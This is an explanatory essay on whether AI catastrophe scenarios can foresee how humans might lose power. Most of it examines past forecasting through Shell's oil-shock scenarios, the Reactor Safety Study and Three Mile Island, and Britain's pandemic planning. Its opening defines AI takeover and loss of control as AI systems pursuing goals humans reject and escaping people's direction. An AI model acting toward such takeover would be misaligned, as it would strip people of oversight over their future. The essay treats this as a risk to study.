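# Can scenarios of AI catastrophe foresee how humans would actually lose power?

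## What a scenario is for, and how to tell whether it was right

An AI catastrophe scenario is a story about how artificial intelligence (AI) could do humanity very large and lasting harm, usually within the next few years or decades. Researchers, think tanks and former employees of AI companies have published many such stories. Everybody dies in some of them, while in others people live on, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decide anything important. Both endings involve *disempowerment*, which is humans' lasting loss of the ability to steer the decisions that matter most to their future.

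Two other terms are close in meaning to disempowerment. *Loss of control* means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An *AI takeover* means that AI systems with goals humans would reject make the most consequential decisions. A takeover that lasts is one form of disempowerment, but a loss of control may be brief or confined to one company's servers.

Readers of these scenarios want to know whether the events in them are the ones to watch for. A *mechanism* is the chain of causes that leads from ordinary conditions to the harm, and a *trigger* is the event that sets it going. In a forest fire, the mechanism involves a dry summer, years of dead wood on the ground and a strong wind, and the trigger may be a cigarette end. A forester can know that a wood is going to burn, and even roughly how the fire will travel, without knowing who will drop the cigarette. People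 who write about AI may be in the forester's position, or they may know much less.

Opinions range from the view that people need concrete stories to prepare, because nobody can drill, budget or write rules for catastrophe in general, to the view that such stories mislead, because events will take a different path and people will have prepared for the wrong one. Psychologists have tested whether vivid detail distorts judgment, and some writers on AI argue that we can know the outcome without knowing the path to it. But planners in other fields faced the same problem decades earlier, and their record is easier to check.

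### Scenarios and forecasts

A *scenario* describes a course of events to explore what could happen, with or without a probability. A *forecast* says what will happen, with a date or probability that lets somebody score it. "Oil will cost more than $10 a barrel by January 1974" is a forecast. A story in which oil-producing countries realize they gain by selling less is a scenario, and a year of flat prices does not refute it.

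Scenario planning is the practice of writing such stories for people who have decisions to make. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as a small set of contrasting scenarios, which present plausible futures and their consequences for the organization without trying to predict what will happen. The Centre for Future Generations applies the method to AI policy in *The future of AI*. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", for instance, progress stalls, and either AI settles into being a useful tool or a late breakthrough spreads through freely downloadable models and sets off a wave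 of automated crime. The ten endings can't all happen, but policymakers are supposed to test a policy against each of them to see where it fails.

Pierre Wack, the French economist who ran Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that forecasts are right too often. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and they are usually right, so their clients come to trust them and are left without help when the world changes. He gave the example of five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 percent. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) reports that corporate planners in the late 1960s also complained that their models relied on recent economic data and could not account for social or political upheaval.

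Wack and his colleague Ted Newland therefore avoided probabilities. According to Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, they knew of an American school that attached likelihoods to its scenarios and a French one that asked what ought to happen, but they followed neither and required only that a story be plausible. In a film made by Shell, the writer Philip Bobbitt says the worst temptation in scenario planning is to think that it concerns the future, when it really concerns decisions in the present. One member of the old team, congratulated on having got the oil crisis right, replied that he and his colleagues were personal trainers, not forecasters. That is a fair description of their aim, but it is also convenient, because it shields them from being judged on wrong predictions.

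### Royal Dutch Shell before the oil shock

The best-known case of scenarios that worked is Royal Dutch Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil shock. In October of that year Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab oil producers then cut their output and refused to sell to countries that backed Israel, and the price of oil quadrupled. Shell, which produced about a tenth of the world's oil and gas at the time, had already been circulating stories of a similar shock among its managers. Management teachers have told the story ever since.

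The team began badly. Since 1965, Shell had used a computerized planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that business would continue as before. In 1971, Wack's group contrasted this with four futures: one without surprises, one in which the governments of producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel, one in which economic growth halved, and one in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil. The numbers were consistent, but the executives had no use for them. The executives were used to betting millions of dollars on exploratory wells, but they could use geology to reason about a well. Wack judged that the four futures gave them raw uncertainty and no way to think about it.

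So the team separated what was already determined from what was still uncertain. Wack explained the idea with a flood. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict this, because the cause has already happened. The planners looked for events in the oil market that had already happened but whose consequences had yet to arrive.

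They found much of it in the interests of the producing countries, which they studied one at a time. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, and the number of years its oil would last at the current rate of production fell steeply in every 1971 future. An Iranian government that worked this out would stop expanding output and start raising prices. Wack insisted that this had nothing to do with hostility to the West, and he thought Shell would do the same in Iran's place. Saudi Arabia had a different reason for a similar policy. The oil companies' plans required it to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn far more than the country could sensibly spend, and oil in the ground kept its value better than money in a bank. When the planners sorted all the exporters by their reserves and their capacity to use the income, they found no country with plenty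 of both, so no country that could supply the extra oil had a motive to do so.

Meanwhile, demand kept rising, by about 20 percent a year in Japan. American gas production had stopped growing, so imported oil had to cover the difference. Spare capacity had made up for every earlier interruption in supply, but it was about to run out.

From these pieces the team built two families of stories and presented them to Shell's top management in September 1972. In the A family, oil supply broke down in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation, and the stories differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage. In the B family, there was enough oil. Wack's team wrote the B stories largely to show managers how much they would have to believe to carry on as usual. One of them needed three miracles. Explorers would have to make large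 finds in every oil province at once, although Shell's staff put the chance at only 30 percent in each. The producing countries would have to willingly deplete their reserves for the benefit of their customers. And there would have to be no wars in the region, natural disasters or unexpected peaks in demand, because there was no spare capacity anywhere.

Shell then took the presentations further down the company. It asked its main operating businesses to test their strategies against two of the A stories, with a gentler B story as a check, and sent planners to warn the governments of the large oil-importing countries. By 1973 the team had dropped the B family. Wack now regarded a disruption as certain, though he conceded that he did not know how soon it would come, how far prices would rise or how the parties would react. This was closer to a forecast without a date than to a scenario. Because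 the timing was uncertain, the planners wrote two "phantom" versions in which the shock arrived five and fifteen years late, and used them to estimate how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

### Four questions, and Shell's answers

People who tell the Shell story usually say the planners were right. We can ask four questions to work out what they were right about, and the same questions apply equally to an accident, an epidemic or a story about AI.

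1. Did the scenario name the right kind of harm, meaning what people stood to lose?
2. Did it name the right mechanism? The trigger needs a separate check, since a writer can get the one without the other.
3. Did it have the right timing, or at least near enough that preparations made on its schedule would have been of use?
4. Did it lead to useful action by somebody in a position to act?

A set of contrasting stories has an unfair advantage when judged this way, because if six stories differ enough, one of them will probably resemble whatever happens. The objection doesn't apply to the Shell team because, by Wack's account, in 1972 its members committed themselves to the A family as the most likely outcome, and in 1973 as the only one.

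Shell's planners predicted the kind of harm well but were much less accurate about its size. They foresaw scarce and expensive oil, with inflation, trade deficits and slower growth in the importing countries. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviews the documents in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). In January 1971 the planners could not imagine a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later their most extreme scenario, "Energy Crisis", went no higher than $6.15. Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, and he reports that the actual rise was in line with his expectations. Another paper, in May 1973, did describe a threat to the well-being of the industrialized world, but called this "an extreme assumption". Some of the team also worried that the exporting countries would be unable to put their sudden wealth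 back into circulation, which turned out to be no serious problem.

Wack's group had understood why producers would want to sell less oil for more money, and why importers would have nowhere else to turn, but they had not predicted the October war. Their 1973 scenarios covered war only under the general heading of "accidents", the political and physical events that any oil executive expects sooner or later but cannot date. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, writes that Shell predicted an embargo, which is more than Wack himself claimed. In his scenarios, producers restrained output out of national interest, at a scheduled negotiation. Arab governments actually did it in the middle of a war, and partly because of that war. The tight market explains why their embargo hurt so much, but not why they imposed it that October. Shell's planners had foreseen most of the mechanism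 but not the trigger, which hardly mattered to an oil company deciding whether to build another refinery but mattered more to a government trying to keep the lights on that winter.

The team had tied the break to a date in the diplomatic calendar, and the war brought it forward by about two years. For a company whose refineries take years to build, that error was small but expensive. Anyone who had begun to adapt in late 1972 was making the right changes but had not got far when the war began.

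The evidence on how many had begun is thin, and most of it comes from people who worked for Shell. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers were acting on the scenarios before the shock. He had good reason to put the figure higher, so it deserves some belief. The governments Shell had warned did little, and he concluded that they would respond only after the fact. By his account, the scenarios helped after the shock, when managers from Finland to New Zealand had a shared idea of what was happening to them. He said Shell gave its national companies more freedom to react separately and adjusted faster than it otherwise would have. Shell (2013), looking back on four decades of the practice, claimed financial gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries and installations that it sold or chose not to replace. Jefferson recalls the scenario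 team mainly talking colleagues out of heavy investment, which fits the kind of gain Shell claimed but doesn't confirm the amount.

Other insiders are more skeptical. Wilkinson, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation. They found "no solid examples" of Shell having anticipated events better than other companies did, and they describe the story about the 1970s as mythology. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) traces that mythology to Wack's own magazine articles and to his disciple Peter Schwartz, who took the method into consulting. She adds that historians paid by Shell wrote the company's official history. Some details do seem to have been added to the story later. Wack says his famous image of the coming "Rapids" was part of the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson finds that the term was introduced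 in a document of October 1974, a year after the oil shock.

Turnbull examined Wack's papers and thinks the skeptics go too far. He accepts much of Fosbrook's deflationary account but concludes that the scenarios did influence Shell. He also mentions that other oil companies were giving governments similar warnings at the time, which makes it hard to credit the method with the insight. The ideal comparison would be a rival of Shell's size that had the same information but wrote no scenarios. Shell's crisis scenario may also have been more useful to the company than to the British government. On Turnbull's reading, Shell presented it to the government partly to head off nationalization and steer policy toward the market.

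Evidence from outside the company is modest. Phadnis and colleagues (2017) found that experts preferred more flexible investments after practicing scenario planning, which is encouraging, but preferring them is not the same as getting better results. Chermack and colleagues, who favor the method, concede that it is hard to define and measure. They summarize a study of 24 large Australian companies that were required to write climate scenarios, and many of the companies treated the task as "box-ticking". They also describe planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center who wrote scenarios in 2005 and 2006 that gave commercial spaceflight a large role. The center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and wrote more familiar scenarios instead. Over the following years, the center still moved toward the partnerships described in the rejected scenarios. One of the two people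 who report this had worked at NASA for over thirty years, so this account also comes partly from an insider.

Shell's earlier success did not make its planners right the next time. In 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would overthrow him, but only one colleague on the scenario team took the idea up. A Shell document of June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Jefferson writes that Wack and Newland were incorrigible optimists who paid too little attention to the growing danger in the Middle East. He is not a neutral judge of a colleague who got most of the credit, but no one disputes that the second oil shock, in 1979, surprised many in the oil business.

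Useful action also depends less on the other three answers than one might expect. The early scenarios in which oil prices rose also led Shell to expect that coal and nuclear power would prosper, and in 1973 it bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a builder of nuclear reactors. The reactor could not be built profitably at realistic prices, and Shell sold its stake in 1981. Shell later did better in Russia. Vecchiato, in a study of its gas business there, reports that the company's scenarios had identified the rising importance of gas and pipelines and the Russian government's growing interference, but had not foreseen the changes that occurred. Managers who had worked with those scenarios still noticed the changes and responded well, and for almost a decade Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting Russian gas.

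## Three Mile Island: an accident whose type was on the list

Shell's planners worked with a handful of stories and never claimed that the set was complete. In the summer of 1972, while they were writing about oil, a team of American engineers began something more ambitious. They wanted to list every important way in which a nuclear power plant could have a serious accident, and to put a probability on each. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. The outcome was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its document number. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

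Three and a half years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. Rasmussen's team had listed that type of accident and ranked it high, but they had not listed the particular sequence of events. People who study accidents still disagree about how much that omission matters.

### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. The chain reaction stops almost at once, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep giving off heat, at first a few percent of full power, which is enough to melt the fuel if there is no water to cool it. The team reasoned that only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity, so they limited their search to ways a plant can lose its water or its means of removing heat.

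An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. It splits into success and failure at each safety system, in the order the plant needs them. Four systems, one of them electric power, give 16 paths. The analyst can strike out many of them, because the other three systems can't run without power, which rules out every path on which the power fails and another system works. Even so, the event trees for one of the two reactors in the study covered about 130,000 conceivable sequences.

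A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. It breaks a failure down into the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and repeats this until it reaches parts, such as valves and switches, whose failure rates engineers know.

The NRC study illustrates its method with the loss of electric power to the safety systems. The plant needs alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current to switch them on. Alternating current can come from the public grid or the plant's own diesel generators, so it fails only if both do. If the grid is down in 1 case out of 100, the diesels fail in 1 case out of 10, and these failures are independent, the chance of losing alternating current is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If direct current also has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one of the two is about 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

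Now suppose there is also a 1 in 200 chance of a flood that brings down the power lines and submerges the diesels. Alternating current then fails with a probability of about 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006, and the chance of losing power rises from 0.002 to 0.007. The grid and the diesels are as reliable as before when there is no flood, but a single shared cause has more than tripled the chance of losing power. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities without looking for shared causes will greatly underestimate the risk.

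Earlier analysts had done that. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, hired a Californian company to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC, reports that the estimates went as low as one in 10<sup>16</sup> per year. At that rate a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first disaster. The commission decided not to publish the estimates and blamed the large error on the difficulty of estimating shared causes of failure.

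Rasmussen's team looked for shared causes of failure at every stage. At the Surry plant in Virginia, for instance, they found that the backup pumps feeding the steam generators would fail about 4 times in 100,000 when the grid was up, but 15 times when it was down. Without the grid, some of those pumps ran on electricity from diesel generators, one of which was shared by two reactors. The team expected a reactor to lose the grid about once in five years, and a fifth of those outages to last more than an hour. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 gives 6 chances in a million per year of a melted core. Using the pump failure rate for when the grid was up would have given less than 2 in a million.

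At first, the team judged that large electrical fires would add little to the risk. Then in March 1975, shortly before the final version came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. This prompted the team to analyze the fire and estimate that such fires could add about a fifth to the chance of a melted core from all other causes. They reasonably considered this to be within their margin of error.

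### What the study ranked highest

For Surry, the NRC study gave these estimates, expressed here per million years of running one reactor:

| What starts the accident | How often it happens | How often the core melts as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Large break in the cooling system, wider than about 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| Medium leak, 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| Small leak, half an inch to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |
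| Transient, meaning any disturbance that requires a shutdown | 10 million | at least 6 |

Most of the 20 melted cores in the third row come from two paths through the event tree. In the first, the emergency pumps fail to inject water. The study's figures imply that this happens after about 9 in 1,000 small leaks, which accounts for 9 of the melted cores. In the second, the pumps inject water at first but the plant fails to keep it circulating, which accounts for about 6 more.

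Regulators had concentrated on the first row. They required designers to prove that a plant could survive a list of "credible" accidents, the most severe of which was the sudden break of a very large pipe. A small leak is a different kind of accident as well as a lesser one, though it seemed natural to assume that a plant that could cope with the worst leak could cope with a smaller one. Bartel explains that a large break empties the system so fast that the pressure collapses, and automatic pumps can then pour in a lot of water at low pressure. In a small leak the pressure stays high, and the plant depends on weaker high-pressure pumps and on operators who use them correctly.

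The team did count human mistakes, including errors in testing and maintenance. After a large break, operators have to realign the cooling system when the first stage of emergency injection ends, and the estimate for that step depended largely on the chance that they would get it wrong. In that example, however, the operators know what has happened and mishandle a task. Bartel confirms that the analysis of Surry contained no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they had misunderstood the state of the plant.

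Outside reviewers saw the gap before the accident. Congressman Morris Udall complained in 1977 that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed a committee under the physicist Hal Lewis to examine it. In its September 1978 report, the committee praised the method but found that the study had not dealt properly with human error, fires and earthquakes. It also found that the regulator had done too little work on transients, small leaks and human errors, all three of which occurred together in the accident six months later.

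### The morning of March 28, 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two separate water circuits. Water in the first flowed past the fuel under high pressure and carried the heat to the steam generators. There it boiled the water in the second circuit, and the steam drove a turbine. At 4:00 a.m. the main pump feeding the second circuit stopped. With nothing to take the heat away, pressure rose in the first circuit, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically (Marsh 2023, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*). So far this was an ordinary transient, of the sort Rasmussen's team expected about ten times a year.

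The backup feed pumps should have taken over, but no water reached the steam generators. Bartel attributes this to an unauthorized maintenance procedure. The operators did not notice at first because the control room indications were ambiguous, but they later corrected the problem.

More seriously, the relief valve stuck open when it should have closed after the pressure fell. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light responded to the electrical signal sent to the valve and not to the valve's position. The reactor now had a small leak of cooling water through the valve that the operators didn't know about.

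The operators judged how much water was in the first circuit by the level in the *pressurizer*, a tall tank connected to it. In normal operation the lower part of the tank holds water and the upper part holds steam, which cushions changes in pressure. If the circuit loses water through a broken pipe, the level in the tank usually falls. But this leak was at the top of the tank. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even as the reactor lost water.

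The emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting water at high pressure. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since the circuit would then lose its cushion. When they saw a high level, they concluded that there was too much water and cut the flow. The meter correctly showed the level in that one tank, but the operators took it for the amount of water in the whole system. Bartel describes this as misreading a meter, but the error was in what they inferred from the reading.

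For over an hour, the large circulation pumps kept the fuel cool enough by driving a mixture of water and steam past it. Then the steam made the pumps vibrate, and the operators switched them off to prevent damage. The fuel overheated and began to melt. The leak stopped only when somebody closed a second valve behind the stuck one, more than two hours into the accident.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment failures started the accident and made it harder for the staff to recognize what was happening. It said that improper actions by the staff turned a minor incident into a serious one, and that deficient training had left them unprepared. The commission summed up the main cause as "people-related problems and not equipment problems", according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The operators had followed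 a rule they had learned, but it was the wrong rule for the situation. Another crew had already done the same, so the commission's finding should not be read as a verdict of carelessness.

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on September 24, 1977. Babcock & Wilcox designed both its reactor and the one at Three Mile Island. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls an event that began almost exactly like the later accident.

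A false signal closed a valve and cut off feedwater to one of the steam generators. Pressure in the primary circuit rose. Over the next 40 seconds the relief valve received nine signals to open and close, according to an NRC event report, and after one of them it stuck open. The NRC's *Precursor Description and Data* gives the rest of the sequence. The operator shut down the reactor by hand. Within six minutes the water was hot enough to boil at the reduced pressure, and the pressurizer level reached its maximum. Derivan's crew stopped the high-pressure pumps, as the crew in Pennsylvania would do 18 months later. But after about 25 minutes the operator realized that the relief valve was open and closed the second valve behind it.

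He also had more room for error. The reactor was running at only 7 to 9 percent of full power, according to the engineer Joe Kelly's testimony to the President's Commission, which the NRC keeps on file. Its fuel therefore gave off much less heat after shutdown than the fuel at Three Mile Island, which had been running at nearly full power. Davis-Besse was a *precursor*, an earlier and smaller event that involves part of the same mechanism as a later catastrophe. It did not cause the damage that Three Mile Island did.

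The warning reached people who could have acted on it. The plant's owner reported the event to the regulator's regional office, and an early NRC notice described it as a loss of coolant pressure caused by a failed relief valve. This was accurate but directed attention to the valve, so a reader at another plant might check the valves there and learn nothing about why a crew had turned off its emergency cooling.

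Kelly, who worked in engineering at Babcock & Wilcox, saw the more important problem. On November 1, 1977, he sent a memo suggesting that the company warn its customers. Devanney, whose account is openly partisan, says a different department wrote the operating procedures and trained the operators. He says one of its staff replied that the crew at Davis-Besse had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well.

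Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, tried again three months later. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), he raised "a serious concern" that operators might stop the high-pressure pumps early in a leak. He insisted that the pumps run at full flow until they could fully offset the reactor's heat. His diagnosis was correct, and the remedy would have cost almost nothing, but thirteen months later the company had still not passed the instruction on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

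Part of the explanation is that one department understood the danger while another wrote the instructions. The harmless outcome at Davis-Besse also weakened the warning, because people at Babcock & Wilcox could treat it as proof that the operators knew what they were doing, even though the result would have been very different in a reactor at higher power.

### What the list got right

The study was right about the kind of harm, except that it left out damage to the plant itself. Rasmussen's team had concluded that most meltdowns would kill nobody, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity for long enough. Three Mile Island killed nobody, and the containment largely worked. The team also expected the most likely meltdown to cause less than a million dollars of damage, not counting the plant. Marsh puts the cost of the accident at $973 million in 2012 dollars,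 so the study would have been a poor guide to an electricity company's own financial risk.

The study was right about the broad mechanism. It had singled out small leaks as the most likely route to a melted core, and it treated the loss of feedwater as a routine trigger. But it left out the step in which operators turn off the cooling. Surry's reactor came from a different manufacturer than Three Mile Island's and had different steam generators, so nobody should have expected an exact match, but the missing step had little to do with the make of the reactor.

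The study estimated a rate of one melted core per 20,000 years of reactor operation, or one in 200 years for a hundred reactors, but gave no date. At that rate, even if a hundred reactors had been running from the day the study came out, the chance of a melted core by March 1979 would have been under 2 percent. One early accident cannot refute such a rate. It is also unclear whether this accident counts, because the core melted only partly and the study assumed for simplicity that a core melts either completely or not at all. Still, the accident is a reason to suspect that the rate was too low or was stated with too much confidence. The Lewis committee had already concluded that the study team underestimated its uncertainty.

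The record is worst on useful action. Saul Levine, who had run the project alongside Rasmussen, used the results in 1975 to check the existing regulations and found that some were too strict and others inadequate. But the public argument was about whether reactors were safe. The NRC study's summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Supporters of nuclear power used the study as proof that reactors were safe, and opponents attacked it as propaganda. In January 1979, after the Lewis report, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, and newspapers reported that the agency had disowned its safety study. The small leak happened two months later.

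The study's most useful finding was that regulators were paying too much attention to large breaks and too little to small leaks. Its probability estimates for the two differed by a factor of six or seven, which was enough to act on even if both estimates were several times too low.

### A car that will not start

Lists can also mislead people who take them seriously. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice what a fault tree leaves out. The full version of their tree, for a car that fails to start, had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every hundred starting failures belonged to each branch.

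Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw the same tree with three branches removed. Shortening the diagram does not make a car more reliable, so the second group should have assigned every failure from the missing branches to "all other problems".

University students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8 percent, and gave the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches a total of 39 percent. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. They should have given "all other problems" about 47 percent, but they gave it only 14. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches and gave "all other problems" 23 percent, when it should have been about 61. Both groups spread most of the missing probability over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

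*Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it into two, while adding detail to the whole tree had little effect. So whoever draws the tree can shift people's judgment of the risks without stating anything false.

The results don't transfer directly to nuclear engineering, because Rasmussen's team calculated most of its probabilities from failure records, while the students were guessing. But engineers also have to decide where to stop listing possible failures, and in the NRC study the team admitted that there is "no way of proving" that a list of accidents is complete. The team thought it unlikely that it had missed anything that would change the overall risk much. It was judging the size of "all other problems", and the experiment suggests that people who have just looked at a long and careful list are likely to judge this poorly. The same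 category turns up again when AI researchers compare stories of takeover.

### Could any list have been long enough?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. He thought this problem was more basic than a few missing branches, and Three Mile Island was his leading example.

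His argument depends on two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. He calls a system *complex* when its parts affect each other in ways that are unfamiliar to the people running it or hidden from them, and *tightly coupled* when one step follows another quickly, with little slack or chance to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled: things go wrong in odd combinations, but there is usually time to sort them out. A production line may be tightly coupled but simple, so everyone can see where it has stopped. In a system with both properties, small failures combine in ways nobody has imagined, and the effects spread before anybody can work out what is happening. There are far too many possible combinations to list. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. At Three Mile Island, the leak came from a relief valve meant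 to protect the reactor.

Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. If he is right, investigators will be able to name, after each disaster, something that someone should have done, but the next accident will happen in a different way.

Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis committee who later directed the NRC's research, takes nearly the opposite view of the study. Forty years later, he told an audience at the agency that the study had missed no important accident sequences. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* likewise credits it with identifying key weaknesses that led to Three Mile Island. Both judgments come from inside the profession. But the ranking of small leaks was in print in 1975, and it is hard to call the accident unimaginable when a crew at Davis-Besse had already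 been through most of it and Dunn had described the dangerous step in writing.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an item on the list. If "a small leak, followed by failure of emergency cooling" counts, Budnitz is right that the study contained it. Perrow is right that nobody could have written down in advance every sequence as detailed as the actual one, which included a maintenance error, a stuck valve, a misleading light and a crew worried about too much water. But preventing the accident didn't require knowing the full sequence. Dunn's rule would have worked whichever valve had stuck and whatever had made it open, because it dealt with a step that many sequences had in common. In that respect it resembles later methods of hazard analysis that start from the losses to avoid.

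Bartel counts another type of accident, the loss of all alternating current at a plant, among the important sequences that the study had identified, yet the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. In 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency supply took over as planned. Then a tsunami disabled the emergency supply too, and three cores melted. This type of accident had been on an American list for 36 years, but the plant's defenses could not survive a shared cause, a flood much like the one in the arithmetic above.

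Perrow's argument is stronger when applied to organizations. A company that builds reactors receives many warnings, most of which lead to nothing, and after an accident it is easy to pick out the memo that mattered. The managers who set aside Dunn's memo did not have the benefit of hindsight, but they did have a recent case in which what he warned about had already happened.

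## COVID-19: the right kind of disaster, planned for in the wrong form

The British government also kept a list of possible disasters, and from 2005 until just before the COVID-19 pandemic it ranked pandemic influenza first. In 2018 officials told a new health secretary that the chance was about 3 percent a year, because there had been three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century, and that a bad one could kill 750,000 people. Like the estimate for melted reactor cores, this was a rate and did not predict when the disaster would happen. COVID-19 resembled the expected disease in that it attacked the lungs, spread around the world and killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, but it was caused by a coronavirus rather than an influenza virus.

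A public inquiry into Britain's preparations, led by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1*). Yet four years before COVID-19, British officials had spent a day rehearsing a coronavirus outbreak. Either the planners had the wrong scenario, or they had the right one and did too little about it.

### Four rehearsals

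Governments rehearse their response to pandemics with tabletop exercises. Organizers write a fictional outbreak, reveal it to officials in stages and note where the response fails. Two British and two American exercises took place shortly before COVID-19. One concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that people first caught from camels and that has killed about a third of known patients.

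| Exercise | Outbreak the organizers assumed | Main recommendation | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (Britain, February 2016) | Travelers bring MERS to England; 50 confirmed cases | 12 actions, including a plan for quarantine | Some guidance; no settled policy on compulsory quarantine |
| Cygnus (Britain, October 2016) | Influenza infects up to half the population | Plan across government for a severe pandemic, with emergency laws and extra capacity in care | Officials drafted a law but had completed only 8 of 22 lessons by June 2020 |
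| Crimson Contagion (United States, January to August 2019) | Influenza from China kills 586,000 Americans | Settle who is in charge, and secure money and protective equipment | Draft report in October 2019; the same problems recurred in 2020 |
| Event 201 (New York, October 2019) | A new coronavirus kills 65 million people in 18 months | Governments and companies should plan together for supplies, trade and vaccines | Published in January 2020, too late to act on |

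Cygnus dealt with the disease at the top of the government's list, and the exercise went badly. The journalist Peters quotes its main finding, that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. He also reports evidence to the inquiry that central government kept the lessons secret from local authorities, although they are responsible for much of the care of old and disabled people.

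The Event 201 exercise came closest to the real disease. Its organizers, led by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, imagined a coronavirus that people with mild symptoms could pass on. But they held it about ten weeks before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of cases, so it provides some evidence about foresight but almost none about preparation. They also urged governments to keep travel and trade going, but many governments soon closed their borders.

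### Two scenarios and the gap between them

British planners wrote one "reasonable worst case" for each type of risk. For influenza, they assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die, which is about 840,000 deaths in a country of 67 million. For any other new infectious disease, they assumed in the 2019 assessment that 2,000 people would fall ill and 200 would die. The influenza death toll was about 4,000 times higher, and the planners had no scenario in between.

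The planners based the smaller number on SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. People with SARS were contagious mainly once they were visibly ill, so health workers could find patients, trace their contacts and isolate them before they infected anyone else. The planners assumed that this would work again. Many people infected with influenza have no symptoms, and the government's 2011 pandemic strategy treated the spread of the disease as more or less unstoppable. The strategy was mainly about how hospitals, care services and mortuaries would cope.

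COVID-19 combined features of both scenarios. People could pass it on before they felt ill, so it spread on the scale of influenza. But isolation and distancing could slow it, and planners had counted on those measures only for rare diseases. Hallett says COVID-19 fell into a strategic gap between the two scenarios, and that neither covered border screening, quarantine or contact tracing on a large scale. Like the people who saw a shortened fault tree, the British planners seem to have thought too little about what their two scenarios left out.

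They also had no plan for using the time before the disease took hold. The 2011 strategy had advised against relying on local measures to "buy time". About twelve weeks passed between the detection of the Wuhan cluster and March 23, 2020, when the prime minister ordered people to stay at home. By March, British infections were doubling roughly every three or four days, so a week of waiting multiplied them by about four. The effect of the delay was harder to notice because people could spread the virus before they had symptoms, and hospitals saw only those who had caught it some time earlier.

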